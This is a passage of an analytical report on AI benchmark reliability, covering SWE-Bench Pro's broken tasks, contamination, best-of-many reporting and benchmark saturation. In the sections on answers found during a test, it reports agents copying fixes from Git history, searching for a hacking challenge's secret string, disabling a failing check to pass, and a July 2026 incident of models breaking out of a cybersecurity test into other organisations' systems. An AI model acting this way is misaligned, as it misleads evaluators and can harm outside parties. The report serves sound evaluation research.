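Five months later OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and described the process in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, where they could run tests and look for conventions that might settle an ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed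 each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews disagreed most about lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline in 4.1%. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share may be higher.

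Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, published a corrected version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 480 of the 731 tasks were repaired or removed. Its count of faults by type suggests whether the errors tended to raise or lower scores.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers it |
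| Requirement missing from the instructions | 141 | Lowers it |
| Tests too lax or aimed at incidental details | 34 | Raises it |
| Instructions that give away the solution | 22 | Raises it |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total overstates how many tasks were seriously broken. For 223 of the tasks it counts, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. Excluding those leaves 257 tasks, or 35%, close to the figure from OpenAI's engineers.

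Datacurve, a startup, had studied the same problem in May. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the task. By this standard, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These are apparently shares of all attempts, because they add up to the one-third of wrong verdicts that VentureBeat also reports. If so, the tests understated the models' average success rate by about 15 points.

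Datacurve published these results to promote its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. This commercial interest is not a strong reason to reject its finding that SWE-Bench Pro's graders are more often too strict than too lenient, because Dan and colleagues' count agrees. The near-perfect figures for DeepSWE deserve more doubt. *Veritas* reports an audit of the official graders for three benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and the audit found errors in both directions, with leniency more common. On Agents' Last Exam, another of the three, 27 of 82 tasks had a grader that accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

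### How models passed tasks that auditors called broken

In the eight months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound. By the pipeline's count 531 were not broken, and by the engineers' count 482. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right.

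Lax tests explain only part of this. A task with lax tests is broken but easy to pass, and the pipeline found about 30 such tasks while the engineers found about 69. A model that passed all of them would still need to pass at least 26 other broken tasks by the pipeline's count, or 36 by the engineers'.

The model may also have guessed what strict tests required. Developers follow conventions, so a model that has read a lot of code will often choose the same name or error message as the original programmer. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks whose tests Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, compared with 88% of the others. If the leading model on SWE-Bench Pro passed every task with lax tests and 31% of the other broken tasks, it would have passed 83 broken tasks by the pipeline's count. It would then have needed to solve 95% of the sound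 tasks to reach 80.3%, or 96% by the engineers' count. Both rates are plausible for a frontier model, so sound tasks, lax tests and guessing could together account for the whole score.

That does not prove that they did, because the 31% may include answers that models remembered. A model might have seen the original repair in training, or copied it from the repository's history during the test. The auditors may also have been too strict about missing details that a competent developer could have worked out. In Scale AI's review, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks its audits had identified.

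These explanations predict different things:

- If lax tests are responsible, stricter tests should reject many of the patches that passed. Yu and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified and rejected about a fifth of them. They were able to strengthen the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro.
- If models infer the details from the code, they should do much worse when asked for those details without access to the repository. If they remember them, hiding the repository should matter less, and models trained before the repair became public should do worse than later ones. Aggarwal and Hu propose this comparison but have not run it.
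- If models copy the repair during the test, their scores should fall when testers remove the repository's later history and block access to the internet.
- If the auditors were too severe, engineers who have seen neither the tests nor the original repair should be able to pass the tests from the original instructions. Dan and colleagues used this kind of blind check on instructions they had edited, but not on the originals.

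Dan and colleagues examined 27 repairs to the benchmark's task instructions, 18 of them on tasks that every configuration had failed before. After the repair, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18, so the auditors were right that missing details had blocked capable models on these tasks. With internet access blocked and the later history removed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so it doesn't need to copy from either to do well on the repaired set. But Dan and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions don't address fixes that a model memorised in training, and a score on corrected tasks doesn't show how an earlier model passed the faulty ones.

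### Whether faults affect all models alike

If no model can pass the faulty items, a buyer choosing between two models might not care about them. Each model's score is then its success rate on the sound items multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the share of faulty items, so the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. FrontierMath, where corrections changed the ranking little, roughly fits this description.

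Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified inflate some submissions' scores more than others. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading submissions and rejected 19.8% of them. The first-placed submission fell 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2%, and dropped to fifth, while the second-placed one lost only 12 points and moved into first. Weak tests had therefore credited the original leader with 23 more tasks than the runner-up. All 30 submissions changed rank, but this is weaker evidence of uneven inflation than the unequal losses, because the top five had been within 2.4 points of one another and a first-placed submission is more likely than most to have benefited from lax tests.

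Overly strict tests also affected submissions unequally. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each, and 28 would change rank. These gains are upper limits, since some patches are probably wrong. Errors from strict and lax tests partly cancel out in the total, so a score can be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

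Some faults penalise particular habits. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader failed when a model had edited a sample file that the hidden tests also needed to change. Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. A model that left such files alone would have avoided the problem, even if its work was less thorough.

Faulty items matter most when scores are near the top of a benchmark, because the best models solve nearly every sound item and most of the differences between them come from the faulty ones. In Vals AI's results, the three leading models on SWE-bench Verified scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The gap between first and third is four tasks, and OpenAI's auditors had found 82 flawed tasks in the benchmark.

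Even if faults affected every model equally, they would still distort absolute scores, which matter to anyone who forecasts progress or sets a threshold. OpenAI's safety framework relies partly on coding evaluations, and a score that is too low could cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability, whatever the model's rank.

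## Contamination and training toward the test

A model that has memorized a project's original fix has an advantage on both sound and faulty tasks, and better tests and answer keys do not remove that advantage.

Contamination means that a model has had access to a benchmark's items, their answers or close variants, in training or during the test. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are online with their answers.

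### How answers reach a model

The most direct form of contamination is a verbatim copy of benchmark items in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways contamination can happen. A web crawler may collect the benchmark's files, someone may include similar questions in training examples, or a developer may add the items on purpose to raise a score. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even restricted items can reach a model indirectly, for example when a developer trains it on another model's output.

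Paraphrased and translated test items are harder to filter out than exact copies and can be almost as useful to the model. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with only 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level.

A model can learn the answer to a benchmark item from published discussion of the solution, even if the item itself never appears in its training data. For a SWE-bench task, that discussion might be a blog post, a tutorial or the project's release notes.

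Finally, a model can find the answer during the test. An agent with web access may come across the benchmark's files, and a coding agent may find the fix in the repository's history. This can happen even if the training data is clean or the benchmark was written after the model's training ended. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's authors can't certify anyone else's score as free of this form of contamination, because it depends on what the model did in that particular run.

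### Practice and training toward the format

A developer can legitimately train a model on thousands of programming tasks like those in a benchmark, just as a student can work through similar problems before an exam. If the model becomes better at programming in general, its higher score reflects a real improvement.

Training toward a benchmark's format is a less clear case. Teaching a model to finish with "Answer: C" stops it from losing marks for formatting, and probably makes its GPQA Diamond score a better measure of its scientific knowledge. But teaching a model to write in a style that a particular grader rates highly can raise scores without making the model more capable.

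In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% data from Arena, the site where visitors vote between two models' replies. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the Arena's style with a language model as judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while other tasks showed little benefit. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is not the Arena and has no human voters. Singh and colleagues had noted that scores on the two correlate at 98.6%, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show how much a model trained specifically for ArenaHard would gain with human voters.

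Angulo and colleagues suggest a useful test for borderline cases. Prior access matters when it lets the model reach the score by a route other than the capability that the score is supposed to show. The verdict therefore depends on the claim as well as on the data, as three examples show:

- **A private medical test based on published case reports.** Nobody leaked the questions, but the model has read the reports. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of the literature, reading it is fair preparation. If it is meant to measure diagnosis from evidence, a model that recalls a report's conclusion has skipped the work.
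- **A new word problem on an old template.** The model has never seen the problem or its answer, so this isn't contamination in the sense used here, although Angulo and colleagues include it in their wider definition. They recommend changing names and numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. A clear drop in the score would suggest that the model learned the template rather than the reasoning.
- **A coding agent that looks things up.** Under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an agent may read a library's documentation and then write its own solution. It scores zero if it downloads the reference solution, even if it rewrites it. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its credit.

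The last rule makes sense for a capability score, since the agent did the work. The failed search is still some evidence of the agent's tendency to look for shortcuts, which the score doesn't measure.

### Detecting contamination

The oldest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders search the web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of each benchmark's items online. Such a search misses paraphrases, translations and private training data. It can also flag an item wrongly, for instance when the question quotes a famous passage that appears online without the answer.

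A canary string is a unique random sequence placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can exclude any document that contains it from training data. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on something that contained it. This method misses copies without the string, such as a question that someone pasted into a forum. It can also wrongly suggest that a model trained on test items when it learned the string from a page about the benchmark that had none. An agent can even cheat by searching the web for a task's canary to find the task's files, and Artificial Analysis tells its judge to look for this.

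Memory probes examine the model itself. Some prompt it to recite an item or fill in a missing part. Others measure the probability it assigns to the item's exact words, which should be unusually high if the text is familiar. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that these statistical signals become much less informative at the scale of real training, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that later training on human feedback can erase them. Predictable wording can also produce the same signal as familiar wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can alter the result. Successful recitation is more convincing, but a model may use knowledge that it can't recite, and it may work out an answer from clues in the question instead of remembering it.

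Testers can also compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) set up this comparison with facts sorted into intervals of two months or less. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen the older answers, but newer items may simply be harder or cover subjects the model knows less about. The absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either, because a new item may have an old source.

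Writing a new parallel test avoids relying on dates. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems matched in difficulty to the public benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

DeepSWE, from May 2026, applies part of this idea to software. According to Epoch AI, its tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never submitted to the public projects concerned. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that contamination may have helped some models on the older test. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because DeepSWE is much harder. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, and its instructions are less than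 half as long. To isolate contamination, the new test would have to be as hard as the old one, as GSM1k was meant to be. A new test's protection against contamination is also temporary. Datacurve published the DeepSWE tasks and the agents' complete work on them, so models trained since then may have seen both.

### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination on SWE-bench Verified in 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. In one, the hidden tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes, which a programmer working on the issue at the time could not have read.

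To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, hidden tests and gold patch (the human programmer's original fix). It had 15 turns per task and could vary its questions, the tested model's standing instructions and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge labelled how much new detail about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

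All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash gives the clearest evidence. From a task's ID alone, it wrote out the repair to Django's username check, including the new text pattern and the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received the ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and proposed stopping early if either the username or the password was missing. The hint didn't mention the password, but the real repair checks for it. A good programmer might have thought of that too.
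- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment word for word. But the repair consisted of deleting that comment and the code below it. The quoted lines come from the old version of the file, which the model would receive during the test anyway, and GPT-5's question had already said that the aim was to stop what this code did. The example shows that Opus had memorised Astropy's code but says little about whether it remembered the repair.

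OpenAI did not publish how many tasks had strong evidence of contamination, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't show how much memory helped the models in a normal run. In the probe, GPT-5 had the answer and many chances to prompt the models for matching details, which doesn't happen when a model takes the test. OpenAI's contamination checks on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch from memory. This was one reason OpenAI recommended that benchmark, before it found the faulty tasks.

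### Answers found during a test

SWE-Bench Pro also left the original repair where agents could find it. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated copy of the software environment, which included the project's full history in Git, the tool that records every change to the code. That history ran past the starting point of the task, so an agent could list the saved changes, find the repair and copy it into its answer.

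VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied answers in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Copied answers made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The figure for Google's Gemini models was around 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied answers. These percentages rest on roughly 90 runs per model, so 12% is about eleven runs, and a language model classified the runs. Still, the Git commands in the logs leave little doubt about what the agents did.

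Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Copying can't explain the whole change, since the two tests also differ in difficulty and grader quality.

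Earlier checks had found far less copying. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for copying. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded with answers from the internet. For SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 0.1%. CAISI found that GPT-5 had searched online write-ups of hacking competitions for the secret string it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a system. Opus 4 had looked at later changes in a project's history, but not at the repair it needed. Models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

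CAISI treats these cases separately from grader gaming, where a model gets the grader to accept work that doesn't do the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini once switched off a failing check in the code instead of fixing the fault that triggered it. The difference matters because hiding the answer won't stop a model from gaming the grader.

DeepSWE closes one route by removing the later history. Blocking the internet closes another, but agents sometimes need it to install software, which is why CAISI had left it on. Artificial Analysis also allows internet access in its coding index and checks the logs instead. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, an agent judge reads the full log of every passing run, and any run it flags scores zero. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into other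 organisations' systems.

Research agents have the same problem because they search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved the answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, the worst affected benchmark. Old exam questions are especially exposed because study sites and forums copy them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, MedQA.

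### From a seen item to an inflated score

People often move straight from "the model has seen this item" to "the score is too high". The argument needs five premises:

1. The item or its answer was in the training data or within reach during the test.
2. The model retained or found something that helps to identify the answer.
3. It used that information when it took the test.
4. It would otherwise have failed the item.
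5. This happened on enough items to make a noticeable difference to the score.

The easiest premise to support is that models have been exposed to test material. The items and solutions of SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI recovered some of them by probing models from three developers.

A model may train on a page and keep nothing useful from it. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) tested retention with an experiment instead of searching for traces afterwards. The benchmark has 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible values. Only a private list determines which value is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the list can do no better than guess. To compare an exposed and an unexposed version on every task, Singh trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the list.

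Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the data or code. Rewording a benchmark therefore does not reliably remove the gain. The size of the gain is harder to generalize. Every training record appeared 32 times, which should make the effect larger than in ordinary training, but Singh applied the trained changes at only 28% to 44% of full strength, which should make it smaller.

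A log is the best evidence that a model used an existing solution during the test. Git commands and web searches leave a record, but recall from training usually doesn't. GPT-5.2's remark about Django versions is a rare exception, and even there the model might have guessed the parameter's name rather than recalled it.

The premise that the model would have failed without contamination most often goes unexamined. This holds by design in *LeakScale*, since nobody could work out the answers. On an ordinary benchmark, a strong model would have solved many of the contaminated items anyway. In the 2023 contamination report, models did significantly better on contaminated items in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

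The last premise is a matter of arithmetic. If c is the share of items that the model has been exposed to, then

inflation = c × (accuracy on those items with exposure − accuracy on them without it)

Suppose a model would solve 80% of a benchmark unaided and has seen a quarter of the answers. Even if it remembers all of them, its score can rise by only 0.25 × 20 = 5 points.

Wang and colleagues' results for MedMCQA allow a rough estimate of how much leaked answers raised the agent's score. The agent was right 97.5% of the time when it retrieved an explicit answer and 84.4% of the time when it came across only benchmark-related sites. A 13-point gain on about 24% of the questions adds about 3 points overall, close to the maximum of 4% that Wang and colleagues give for any of their benchmarks. Web search as a whole raised the score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the improvement came from something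 other than leaked answers.

The estimate assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard, which is doubtful. The agent did better on questions where it never encountered a suspicious site (90.2%) than on those where it did (86.1%), probably because it searched longer on difficult questions and so came across more sites of every kind.

The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. If it copied answers in 12% of its runs, and those runs made up 18% of its passes, it passed about 67% of all runs and 62% of those in which it didn't copy. If it would have passed 62% of the copied runs without copying, its score would have been between 4 and 5 points lower. If it copied only when it was stuck, its score could have been the full 12 points lower. Either difference could change its place in a ranking, because the GPT models got no benefit from copying.

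### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise a score without training the model on any test items. Late in development, it usually has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all and publishes only the best result, chance inflates the score. The same thing happens when Cognition reports a model's FrontierCode score at whichever effort level scored highest.

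Suppose that ten variants are equally good and that each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, as for a model that scores about 80% on 500 items. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected excess is

1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points

The excess is 1.0 point with two variants and 4.0 points with fifty. It is smaller if all the variants are tested on the same items, because they then share some of their error.

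In practice the variants differ, so selection also finds real improvements. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of ten will score about 3.9 points above the group's average. On average, half of that lead will be real, and the other half would disappear in a retest on new items.

Singh and colleagues argue that selection of this kind distorted the Arena's leaderboard. The Arena let Meta and Google test many models under anonymous names without publishing every result. From January to March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They also submitted the same model twice, as if it were two variants. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers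 work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

LMArena disputes the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It says any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that the scores of the identical models were within each other's margins of error. It also rejects a simulation in the paper that showed a gain of about 100 points, because the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. (The paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.) LMArena calculates that the best of 50 equally strong variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new votes came in.

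The two sides' results are more compatible than they look. The margins on the identical models were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. A 17-point gap would then be unremarkable, as LMArena says. But a developer who could publish the higher of two such scores would still gain 6 points on average, and one with 50 variants would gain about 24. LMArena's lower figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which requires many more votes. Selection therefore matters most soon after a model appears, when its score attracts the most attention. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A fixed benchmark in a launch table has no such correction, because no new test items are added after the developer chooses which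 variant to report.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in defence of the Arena, argues that choosing a variant with a truly better score is harmless, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was more concerned about the unpublished results. He argued that if a company can test dozens of models and publish only the winner, it has an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about the other models.

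A variant can also reliably score higher on the leaderboard without being better for users. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena, and users who tried it were puzzled because they preferred models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from the news site TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". More votes would have made that version's score more precise, but the score still would not have applied to the model that people could use.

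## Saturation

A benchmark is called saturated when the best models all get nearly the same score. This can happen simply because models improve, even if every item is sound and no developer has trained toward the benchmark. The word "saturated" has at least three meanings, and a benchmark can be saturated in one sense but not in the others.

### Human level, the ceiling and a tie at the top

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Its operator, ARC Prize, compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity. But Claude Opus 5 scored only 30.2%, so the test still separates models well. Astra's result also depends on the harness. According to EconoTimes (2026), it scored 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter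 but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

OpenAI uses "saturates" to describe a score near the maximum. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part, equivalent to solving 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. The test can no longer measure how much better a stronger model is than Astra. It can still rank the models below Astra, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Opus 5 73.2%.

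The top five GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%. That gap is four or five questions out of 198, about one standard error, so the benchmark no longer helps a buyer choose among those five models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to its ceiling. The definition leaves out human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. If the top models are indistinguishable but score lower, the paper calls this stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model arrives or when someone repairs faulty items that were holding scores down.

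SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell at the time whether a benchmark is saturated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on it in March 2026. The best score was about 81%, which looked like a ceiling because the benchmark had known faults. Six months later, Vals AI listed a model at 97.0%. The tie was also specific to that test, since the same five models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

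Some plateaus may be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling, which is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The share is 100% for a formal proof but lower for a short story, because what counts as good depends partly on the reader. Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' measure to different kinds of benchmark and found that top scores cluster near 100% on saturated mathematics tests but well below the maximum on most writing tests. This fits the theory, but inconsistent graders could produce the same pattern.

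### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 model reports from large developers between 2022 and 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear rules, regular use and a usable leaderboard, then added others to cover more languages and formats. This left 60. For each one they took the scores of the top five models, written here as fractions from s₁ (first) to s₅ (fifth), and calculated

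SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first- and fifth-place models, measured in standard errors. S, the saturation index, is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

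The result depends heavily on m, the effective number of items. The ordinary formula for sampling error uses the actual number, n. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root. Suppose that the first and fifth models score 81% and 78% on 500 items. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so

SE = √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.78 × 0.22)/22.4) = 0.121

R = 0.03/0.121 = 0.25

S = exp(−0.25²) = 0.94

This counts as very high saturation. With all 500 items, the same models and answers give a standard error of 0.0255, an R of 1.18 and an S of 0.25, which counts as low.

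Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five benchmarks, so the same recalculation is possible for real cases.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | S as published | S with the full n | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
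| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 8.7 |

Under the ordinary formula, the gap between first and fifth place is below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors on MATH-500 and LiveBench but well above it on the other three benchmarks. With the square root, no gap in the table reaches 1.96. Even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors, so those models would be indistinguishable by the paper's test for similar performance.

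The square root of n is a practical choice, because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with the full n the largest would show almost no saturation. A larger standard error is also somewhat justified because leaderboards mix scores from different harnesses, which adds variation that sampling error doesn't include. But the square root doesn't estimate this variation. It makes the standard error 4.7 times larger at 500 items and ten times larger at 10,000, although there is no reason to think that harnesses matter more on longer tests.

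When Akhtar and colleagues tested the choice of m by switching to the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five bins. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. They report that most changes across their checks were between neighbouring bins, although three of the five benchmarks in the table move further. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how tightly their top scores bunch, but the claim that "nearly half are saturated" depends largely on the choice of m.

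The count of saturated benchmarks also includes those where scores have stagnated. The index uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a tie at 79% from a tie at 99%. LiveBench has the highest S in the table with a best score of about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. SWE-bench Verified would have had an S of about 0.99 in March 2026, shortly before its best score rose by 16 points.

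### Age, size, curation and privacy

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those released in the previous two years, 42.9% had high saturation and the average S was 0.51, compared with 54.5% and 0.60 among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the two most consistent effects in a regression that included the other properties. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for age.

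The other consistent finding was that larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula. If two models score 81% and 78%, increasing the test from 500 items to 10,000 lowers S from 0.94 to 0.76, even with the square-root method. Larger tests do separate models better, but showing this did not require the data.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of one that lasted, but its first version has since become saturated. In OpenAI's September table, all five models with a score on that version are between 97.5% and 98.5%. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older, so it is hard to say how much the method of writing matters.

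The study's most surprising claim, that keeping a test private doesn't protect it from saturation, rests on a comparison of four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a comparison this small could easily miss a large benefit. Privacy can't stop models from becoming good enough to solve the whole test, but the study doesn't rule out that it delays saturation.

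Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones, in a comparison of about 30 of each kind. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### How benchmarks replace one another

Each time a well-known benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, developers and testers move to a harder one. Four academic benchmarks are now at different stages of this cycle.

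| Benchmark | Earlier result | Scores in OpenAI's September 2026 table | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A standard test for earlier models | Not listed | Retired from the table |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 92.6–96.0% | Near the ceiling, with the top models tied |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% (GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026) | 57.2–65.0% | Best score on a plateau |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 10% (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, original version) | 73.2–97.6% (corrected version) | One model near the ceiling, the others spread out |

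R&D World reports that in June 2026 Anthropic gave a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5, called the benchmark saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it. Artificial Analysis (2026) still used GPQA in its index in June, but the test is missing from the September list on its *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page.

That list still included Humanity's Last Exam, whose best scores had barely moved for months. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a table of scores by date, shows Anthropic's best model at 64.7% in April and 64.5% in June. Fable 5.1 reached 65.0% in September. Many of the answer keys may be wrong, in which case even a perfect solver might not score much higher, or the remaining questions may be too hard for current models. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the first would be saturation and the second stagnation, and we can't tell which it is from the scores alone. Either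 way, the leading models are tied, since Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are within 1.4 points of one another. Some frontier models further down still trail by more than the sampling error given by the ordinary formula, such as GPT-6 Astra, which was 7.8 points behind Fable 5.1.

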